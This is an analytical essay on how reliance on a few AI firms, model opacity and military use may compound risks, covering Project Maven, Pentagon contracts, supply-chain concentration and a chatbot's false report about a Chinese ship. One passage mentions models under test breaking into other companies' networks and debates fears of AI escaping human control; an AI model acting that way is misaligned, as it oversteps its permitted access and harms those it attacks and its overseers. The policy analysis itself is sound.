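# Concentrated AI Power in Military Use and the Risks to Global Security

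## The claim, its terms and how AI firms came to supply armed forces

Armed forces have used artificial intelligence since the 1960s, mostly as programs that each did one job, such as picking out shapes in an image. In the 2020s they began to buy general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies that also sell them to the public and to businesses. Militaries, including those of the United States and Israel, now apply such models to intelligence reports, plans and lists of possible targets. Not even the engineers who made these models can fully inspect them. The claim is that reliance on a few firms, the difficulty of inspecting their models and military use make each other worse, and together raise the chance of war, mass death or a lasting loss of self-government, on top of the wrongs that military AI can do to individuals. The argument has several steps,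 and any of them could turn out to be weak.

### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text one small piece at a time. The developer trains the model by running an automatic procedure over an enormous body of text. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting what comes next, so the developer does not write rules for its answers. These numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run and alter the model. But the numbers are unlabelled, so someone who has them still can't tell from them why the model gave a particular answer.

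Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell customers access to query them. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, and an army can run them on its own machines without asking the developer.

A military decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides, such as a program that ranks buildings by how likely they are to hold rocket launchers, for an officer to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. For example, a drone might search an area, select a vehicle and strike it. Most publicly known military uses of language models are decision support, and commanders rely on this distinction. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has promised that humans "will always make final decisions on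 what to shoot".

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and once worked on safety at OpenAI. Interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she called the separation "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which gets worse when people are short of time. She gave an example from an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military, which used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but Khlaaf worries about the ones a tired officer lets through. The distinction still matters for blame, since decision support leaves a person who could have refused, but it doesn't reliably show how much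 checking takes place.

### Two kinds of stakes

Ethical stakes are wrongs to particular people, such as when a soldier kills someone unlawfully or a government spies on someone without cause. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, identified what appears to be the first civilian whom the US military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. A military spokesperson then said that US forces have "no way of knowing" whether they used AI in specific strikes. The military has therefore admitted the death, but the relatives have no way to learn whether AI played a part in it. Such a wrong is grave even if it does not lead to a wider war.

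Catastrophic stakes are harms that are very large, hard to reverse and able to spread from where they began. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) define "very large" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, during which participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody took new precautions. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from centralisation of power, two of those closest to the military question, stayed above 10% even with practical precautions.

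Saeri and colleagues stress that those percentages are beliefs. The money threshold is also low, since one very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. If "catastrophic" means mass death, the percentages should be lower.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order then reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it. Repressive governments already disempower people without AI, but Stead and Hobbs worry that AI could make that disempowerment permanent, for instance if a ruler no longer needed the generals and officials who might otherwise remove him.

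An incident in the spring of 2026 carried both kinds of stakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a report in the standard format, which made it look like any other finished intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing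 to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying material and called the operation off. One of CNN's four sources described the report as "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

Had the boarding gone ahead, armed troops would have wronged the crew by seizing them on a false accusation, and might have shot anyone who resisted. Because the ship was Chinese, a death on board could also have begun a crisis between two nuclear powers. It is harder to say how close the incident came to war. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one anonymous person's judgement, the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and a boarding is several steps short of a war.

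### The claim as an argument

Set out in full, the claim has four premises.

1. A few suppliers put the same model in many places, so one flaw can sit in many commands, and in several countries, at once.
2. Opacity lets faults pass unseen. Opacity here means the inability to establish why a system acts as it does, whether the obstacle is the mathematics, a company's trade secrets or a military's classification rules.
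3. Military use gives a fault force and speed, and adds an adversary who may retaliate.
4. States that come to depend on the suppliers oversee them less strictly.

The conclusion is that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks, because each condition removes a safeguard that would have limited the harm from the others. If a freight company's model misreads a shipping document, a container is delayed and a clerk corrects the error. The same error can lead a military command to launch aircraft. Offices that would normally catch the mistake may repeat it if they rely on the same model, and a state that cannot do without the supplier has a reason not to look too hard for the next mistake.

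The parts might compound in this way, but they might also offset each other. A government can inspect four suppliers more easily than forty, and a large firm can afford more testing than a small one. So even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires evidence that the parts do compound.

The ship incident supplies only some of that evidence. It shows how military use can give an ordinary error force and speed. It is not evidence about concentration, because a chatbot from any maker, large or small, could have got the cargo wrong. The evidence on opacity is mixed. The standard format hid where the finding came from, but officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, without examining the model.

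There is reason to expect more such errors, because war creates many situations that an AI system's training did not cover. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026 Risk 4* (2025) contrasts ordinary software, which follows explicit rules, with systems that learn from data and can produce unpredictable outputs in such situations.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts under which AI companies were to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", including forecasts of dangers from their own future products. The reason given in the contracts is sensible, since the companies see the next generation of models first. Khlaaf calls the arrangement a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors instead. Both points can be true, and a state that must rely on a supplier to identify the risks of its own products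 is dependent in the sense the premise requires. The contract language does not establish whether oversight has weakened as a result. Khlaaf thinks it has, and in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished she blames the race with China, which she says gives the industry a way to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications".

### Does talk of doom distract from present harm?

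Some of the sharpest critics of military AI reject the catastrophic framing, or at least the version that was widespread in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test broke into other companies' networks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the odds of extinction above 10%. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, written for The Intercept, the reporter Sam Biddle (2026) complained that the whole world was asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but hardly anyone was putting the question to the Department of Defense. His example was the case of the Chinese ship, in which a human directly supervised the model and the model had no aims of its own.

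Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for executives who would rather not discuss the harms their products already do. She adds that their calls for a slowdown came just as public opposition to data centres was growing.

Khlaaf makes her version of the argument as an engineer. Before joining OpenAI, she worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems, where a system is considered safe if it is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose. She told Democracy Now! that AI companies have replaced those criteria with questions about whether a model is autonomous, has intentions or is conscious, which makes it easy to blame the machine. According to the AI Now Institute's *Researchers Sound Alarm on Dual-Use AI for Defense*, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that fear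 of AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon dominates discussion, while commercial models used in military intelligence and targeting already put civilians at risk. Khlaaf thinks the arguments over companies' "red lines" also miss what she sees as the main problem, the technology's inaccuracy. She has put its accuracy at about 50%, and elsewhere at 30 to 60%. Accuracy varies enormously with the task and the model, so those figures do not give the error rate of any particular targeting system.

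The usual reply is that one system can cause both kinds of harm, and Biddle's own example supports this. He writes that the ship incident could have led to human extinction. That is a stretch, since it would have taken a boarding, a war and a nuclear exchange, but it is a claim about catastrophe. He disagrees with Coxon and Hubinger about the cause. He fears ordinary software that makes mistakes when an army uses it, while they fear software that escapes human control. The book chapter *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* covers both. Its main concern is present-day systems, including those in intelligence gathering and logistics that never fire a weapon, and it treats more capable future systems as a further danger. The dispute does not divide neatly by politics either. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for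 AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

This reply does not fully answer the objection, because attention and money are limited and the two fears call for different tests. A laboratory can spend months looking for hidden aims in a model and learn little about whether it confuses a payment with a payload. The objection also concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Cold War analysts set risk thresholds for nuclear systems, which are still used to judge defence equipment, and that governments have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. If the companies fill that gap with definitions of safety that suit them, the critics have a case even if every warning about catastrophe is sincere.

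### From Project Maven to the chatbots

Whittaker had been involved in this dispute before, as a Google employee. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence, partly because he was worried about China's progress. The Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, began with about $70 million. Drones and satellites were collecting more imagery than analysts could watch, so the team turned to computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects from examples that people have labelled. By December 2017 the team had 150,000 labelled images and expected to have a million within weeks. Its leaders, Colonel Drew Cukor and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, presented Maven as decision support with a human in charge. Shanahan also made clear that it was a pilot for the rest of the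 department.

The Pentagon went outside the traditional arms industry for the skills, and Google was one of the companies that took the work. Many employees protested when they found out. Whittaker helped lead the protests, and some of her colleagues resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. The contract was worth only about $9 million by one estimate, so leaving cost Google little. The project continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. It became what the defence trade calls an integrator, a contractor that builds other firms' models into military software. Cukor's rule was that the vendor kept its platform and the government owned whatever it configured on top, so Palantir owned the underlying product and the Pentagon owned the logic specific to Maven.

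For some years, developers of large language models kept some distance from war, at least on paper. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, when the company removed the ban. The AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* recounts that OpenAI has since signed a deal with a maker of autonomous weapons. Reports later emerged that Israel was using US-made models in its war in Gaza. In the institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, Khlaaf calls them the first confirmation that militaries were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. By March 2025, Maven included language models. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Seven years earlier, Google had walked away from a deal worth a small fraction of that amount.

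## How few firms supply military AI

The four contracts of July 2025 nominally gave the US military a choice of AI suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Fourteen months later Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", by which he meant Anthropic's Claude. The number of suppliers therefore depends on whether one counts contracts or the models people use. It also depends on which part of the supply chain one counts, because the companies that sell models to the Pentagon buy their computing power from other firms.

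### From chip factories to Palantir

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated stage of supply. Most designers of advanced chips own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung and China's SMIC came next with less than 6% each, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher, because it makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

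Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales, puts Nvidia at about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the five designers it covers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google second at about 22%. Such numbers are rough because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Most estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

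A handful of companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) is that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the computing power then in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

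The wider cloud computing market is less concentrated. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, puts Amazon's share at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. Their combined 61% is slightly below the roughly two-thirds they held in early 2024. Military buyers have fewer options than other customers because a cloud needs security authorisation before it can hold sensitive military data.

The next layer is the frontier models. Epoch AI thinks the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was formed when SpaceX bought xAI. No public data show how military use is divided among them.

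Concentration among integrators is just as hard to measure. Palantir is the obvious example, but its share of all defence software would be a poor guide, because a commander who works in Maven has only one integrator, whatever that share is.

Some companies sell in several layers of the AI supply chain. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) contrasts Google, which has its own chips, cloud, models and applications, with Anthropic, which depends on other companies for computing power. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, so it is both a supplier and a competitor. OpenAI's early history shows how much leverage a supplier can have. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained a claim on 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. OpenAI now rents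 from several cloud providers, which shows that this kind of dependence can lessen.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One takes each firm's percentage share of the market, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each firm's share makes large firms count for much more than small ones. A single supplier scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Four equal suppliers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the score rises to 5,200, even though there are still four firms.

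US authorities use the index to judge mergers. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the score appreciably and leaves the market above 1,800, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. A market with four equal suppliers is well above that threshold, one with five scores 2,000, and one with six falls below it.

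The threshold for calling a market "highly concentrated" is a convention that has changed over time. From 1982 until 2010, US antitrust authorities set it at 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), they then raised it to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it back to 1,800. A market with four equal suppliers would have been exactly at the 2010 threshold. The Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, though Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) cautions that its officials may not rely on all the theories in them.

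Applied to the supply chain, the index gives very different scores by layer.

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,300 | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| AI chip design, Q4 2025 | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | about 4,800 | Voronoi |
| Cloud, Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4% | about 1,350 | Haranas |
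| Pentagon frontier-model contracts, July 2025 | Four equal ceilings of $200 million | 2,500 | Albon |

The cloud score is below the threshold, which is evidence against the claim that a few firms control every part of the AI industry. Both chip scores are more than double the threshold.

The index treats the firms in a market as independent, but AI suppliers often are not. Suppose four developers each answer a quarter of an army's queries, which gives a score of 2,500. If two of them rent from the same cloud provider and the other two use separate ones, the score for cloud providers is 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. If three of the four run on Nvidia chips and one on Google's, the score for chip suppliers is 75² + 25² = 6,250. If TSMC made all the chips, the army would depend entirely on one manufacturer, and the score for chip manufacturing would be 10,000.

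These scores measure different dangers, so the worst one should not be taken as the overall answer. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and the army's first problem would be that it could not expand its computing capacity. A cloud failure could cut off every model running on that cloud within minutes. When many offices share a model, they can all receive the same wrong answer while everything appears to be working. The first premise of the larger argument, that many commands can have the same flaw at once, is mostly about models, and the US situation with models has changed quickly.

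### The Pentagon moves from one model to several

Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake mainly because that model could have fallen behind its competitors, in an industry where he said the leader changes "every month". The military's relationship with Anthropic had broken down earlier in 2026 over limits the company wanted on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. Michael said the mistake was independent of that dispute, but his department was still fighting Anthropic in court when he said it.

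His phrase is also too sweeping if taken literally. GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work with more than three million potential users, had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. For several months, the Pentagon used Claude as its main commercial model in classified systems and Gemini on this portal. It had contracts with four suppliers, but an individual user may have had access to only one model.

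That changed over the summer. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official said the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot afford to leave its supplier. Ten days later Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier, and he said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

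Replacing Claude took roughly six months from the formal break with Anthropic. That is quick for the Pentagon and shows that Claude was replaceable, but it would be a long wait during a war. Palantir kept its role in Maven when the models inside the system changed.

It is harder to tell how evenly the Pentagon now spreads its work among ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, because it has not published the split. If each handled a third, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, would be about 3,330. If one handled 80% and the others 10% each, it would be 6,600, even though three models would still be available. Excluding Anthropic removed one of the four companies the Pentagon had chosen in 2025, although its actual use of suppliers became more varied.

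### What "patriotic tech" means

The new suppliers are closer to the state than Google wanted to be in 2018. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) uses the phrase "patriotic tech" for a trend in which commercial AI firms embed themselves in defence and national security and present this as service to their country's aims. Palantir, for example, argued in its April 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the United States. Executives from large technology companies have also joined the US Army to contribute their expertise.

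Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. More recently, companies have begun to advertise this relationship, and both sides have come to need it. A government that sees a firm as vital to national security may loosen its regulation of the firm or even bail it out, and the firm may find it hard to refuse the government. Bego warns that either side could then feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush a harmful deployment. The premise that dependent states oversee their suppliers less strictly rests on this mechanism, but Bego presents it as a risk and does not measure whether it has happened.

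### China and Europe

China has long had a formal doctrine of "civil–military fusion", under which the state expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces and acts as an early customer and patron of the most promising ones. It has a domestic firm at every layer of the AI supply chain: SMIC makes chips, Huawei designs them, Alibaba rents out computing power and DeepSeek publishes open-weight models. Its chip firms are small compared with their American rivals. Huawei shipped about 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's chart.

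DeepSeek's models already underpin some of the Chinese military's experiments with autonomous drones, according to Bego, and are spreading through its other branches. Because the weights are public, DeepSeek could not switch a model off as a cloud vendor might. A Chinese commander therefore has less to fear from a vendor's refusal than an American commander does. Power over Chinese military AI is still concentrated, but it lies with the party-state that directs the firms.

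The two countries' supplies are not fully separate, either. In July 2026 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. If so, two armies that might fight each other have some AI derived from the same models, and counting each country's suppliers would not show this overlap.

Europe has money and promising defence firms but depends on American technology. The EU spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what it spent a decade earlier. Bego reports that venture-backed investment in AI with both civilian and military uses grew by around 80% in a year. Defence technology still attracts about three times as much investment in the United States as in all European NATO countries combined. Torsten Reil, co-founder of the German military AI company Helsing, argues that Europe needs "homegrown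 systems that we control", including control over how much autonomy a weapon should have.

After the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague in 2025, the court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services. Europeans fear that a defence ministry that keeps its plans on an American cloud could lose access in the same way.

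Mistral, a Paris company, is the usual European alternative to American AI models. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a European army could run one in its own data centre without American permission. That would protect the army if a vendor refused to serve it, whether by choice or on a foreign government's orders, but the army would still need to get chips from another supplier. Bego doubts that any country can become fully self-sufficient in AI, except possibly China, and finds that most governments have more modest goals, such as keeping their most critical military systems under domestic control.

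### Has competition already solved the problem?

There is a good case that a market with three or four strong rivals is about as good as the costs of frontier AI allow. The Pentagon saw that it depended on one model, replaced it in about six months and now offers several. Staff can compare them on the same portal, and a vendor whose product falls behind can lose the work. Large suppliers also bring resources that small ones cannot. Corrigan, who favours more competition, accepts that the biggest firms build some of the most advanced models and that the United States would lose ground if they declined.

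The case is convincing on the danger Michael described, a single vendor whose model falls behind, but weaker on three other reasons to care about concentration.

Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots. For example, American firms had spent years building ever-larger language models when DeepSeek, short of advanced chips because of US export controls, surprised them with a more efficient one. A buyer with three vendors that train similar models on similar text is better protected against one vendor's bankruptcy than against a mistake all three make. Market shares do not show how often the vendors' mistakes coincide, which has to be tested.

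New firms also have difficulty entering the market. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which were among the largest obstacles to working with it. Those rules are hardest on new firms without a legal department. Anthropic's exclusion adds a political obstacle, because it shows that the government can remove a capable competitor from the market. The remaining vendors are competing for a customer that has excluded a supplier for insisting on limits, so competition may improve speed and accuracy while leading vendors to ask for weaker restrictions.

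The remaining reason is that switching gets harder as the military relies on a model for more of its work. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let users connect their own software to the models, build agents or use AI inside their inboxes. Using Claude at home, the same official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Switching models in a portal like this is easy because little depends on the model, and users can simply open a different chat window. Claude was harder to remove from the classified systems, and the Pentagon wants agents that do much more than Claude did there. Each agent it builds around a particular model will need to be tested again before it can run on another.

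## How a model's output leads to a military action

The models in the Pentagon's classified systems mostly produce text. That text has to pass through reports, screens and human decisions before anyone fires a missile or boards a ship, so several people have a chance to catch an error. Whether they do depends on what they can see and how much time they have.

US forces organise their strikes around the Joint Targeting Cycle. AP's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) lists its six phases as the commander's intent, target development, analysis, decision, execution and assessment. Language models are used mostly in target development and analysis, before the decision phase.

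### From a satellite image to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck beside a warehouse. The table shows a simplified version of the path that picture takes. The times are rough because the Pentagon does not publish them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can check it | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The scene below the satellite | An image with a time and coordinates | Imagery analysts, who cannot look at every picture | Hours, if nothing is urgent |
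| Data fusion | The image, radar tracks, intercepted calls, old database entries | A box on a map marking a possible missile launcher | An analyst who opens the underlying data | Minutes, depending on how many boxes are waiting |
| Language model | The combined record and related documents | A summary or a label, such as "probable launcher" | The analyst who asked the question | As long as the analyst can spare |
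| Report or target nomination | The summary | A formatted report, or an entry on a list of proposed targets | Supervisors, other analysts, military lawyers | Days for a planned target, minutes for a moving one |
| Approval | The nomination, the available weapons, an estimate of civilian harm | An order or a refusal | The commander and a legal adviser | From under a minute to days |
| Action | The order | A strike or a boarding, then an assessment of the result | The crew, who can sometimes still abort | The flight time |

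A language model changes the kind of evidence analysts see. When an image-recognition system draws a box around a truck, an analyst can still see the truck and tell at a glance that it is a milk tanker. A language model's statement that a warehouse stores missile parts may draw on five documents, and the analyst cannot tell which of them supports it unless the system attaches its sources. Since nobody can reliably establish why a model wrote a particular sentence, the analyst has to check it against the original documents, which takes up time the model was meant to save.

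### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System covers most of this path in one piece of software. It now combines images, radar, infrared readings, location data from intercepted communications and many other feeds. By 2024, the version US Central Command used for operations in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Operators see the combined data on a shared map, which outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces or no-strike sites in blue.

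An operator using Maven can approve or reject a target, rank targets by priority and send the decision directly to a weapons system. Maven also calculates which weapons are close enough, what they carry and how long they would take to arrive. A newer tool recommends which bombers and munitions to assign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" when he demonstrated it at a Palantir conference in 2026.

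Maven's language models let staff ask questions about collections of documents and build assistants for particular jobs without writing code. In September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Maven, said that by June 2026 the agency would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". Because no analyst would have written this intelligence, the officer who acts on it might be the first person to read it critically.

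Earlier reporting put Maven's capacity at fewer than 100 targets a day at first, about 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 once language models were added. These figures measure how many targets the system can process, not how many US forces strike. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 70 officers on 12-hour shifts. At one minute each, seven officers could do it. A command that buys the software to save staff will be tempted to use the smaller team.

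In March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, told the department that Maven would become a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved it to Stanley's office. Maven is therefore past the experimental stage, and the Pentagon is extending it across the department.

### The order to move faster

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy memo that governs this expansion. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out to become an "AI-first" force through seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, striking it and assessing the result.

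That phrase extends the use of AI from the early stages, where many people will still read the output and could catch an error, to the stages just before a strike. It does not authorise a model to fire by itself, and the project's stated purpose includes decision support. But an agent might gather the evidence, draft the nomination and suggest the weapon, leaving a person to approve a package that one system put together. The memo does not specify which of those tasks an agent may do without someone reviewing the result.

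Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

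That might be true in a war with an equally capable opponent, but it is a judgement about two quantities, and the public memo contains no estimate of either. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI and how fast their operations run, along with measures of usage and "mission impact", but no corresponding report on how often the systems are wrong. A programme manager who delays a model for another month of testing will look worse on the speed measures, while the errors this prevents may not be recorded anywhere.

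The department has since widened access to classified work, announcing agreements on 1 May with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the stated aims include helping to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments".

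The Pentagon has kept its principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. However, Schuler notes CNN's finding that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

### What went wrong with the Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 went through nearly all of these steps. The analyst gave the chatbot information about the cargo manifest, and that information came from Special Operations Command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot then fused and interpreted the data in answer to one person's query, work that might once have passed through several people.

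The analyst was the first person who could have checked the chatbot's conclusion that the cargo was nuclear weapons components, but did not catch the error. It is not publicly known how long the analyst spent on it, whether the chatbot showed which documents it had relied on, or whether it was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the distinction between commercial and government systems may matter less than it seems.

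The analyst then had AI rewrite the finding in the standard report format. A commander might have asked where a pasted chatbot answer came from, but commanders treated the formatted report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Officials learned that AI had helped write the report only when they looked into it shortly before the planned boarding, and nobody has explained publicly what made them look. They may have found out through a routine review, which would be a working but late safeguard, or by luck, because someone happened to be suspicious.

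The kind of action also helped, because boarding a ship requires aircraft and an armed team, and preparing them gives people time to change their minds. A missile crew acting on an equally false report might have had only minutes. The people preparing the operation had been approving a false description of the cargo, so human approval protected no one here until someone went back to the evidence.

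The whole account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and some of its most alarming details rest on only two. According to CNN's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other articles about the incident repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

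CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the public has only the sources' word that the report was wrong. I would still be surprised if the basic story were invented, since four people described it and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in denying it.

CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The sources did not say publicly how many errors there had been, so this one could be the worst of a handful or of hundreds.

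### Venezuela, Iran and the school in Minab

The case of the ship is the best documented because someone traced the error to a chatbot. The public knows that US forces used AI in the larger operations of 2026, but knows very little about what the AI did.

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish Claude's role. "Use" could mean summarising Spanish-language documents or choosing which building to enter, and these carry very different risks.

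More is known about the war with Iran. The Washington Post reported that Maven, then running Claude, analysed satellite images, surveillance and other classified intelligence to suggest, locate and prioritise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some may have come from the lists of fixed targets that military planners prepare long before a war. The public record does not show how many of the 1,000 came from Maven, how many of its suggestions officers rejected, or how long they spent on each.

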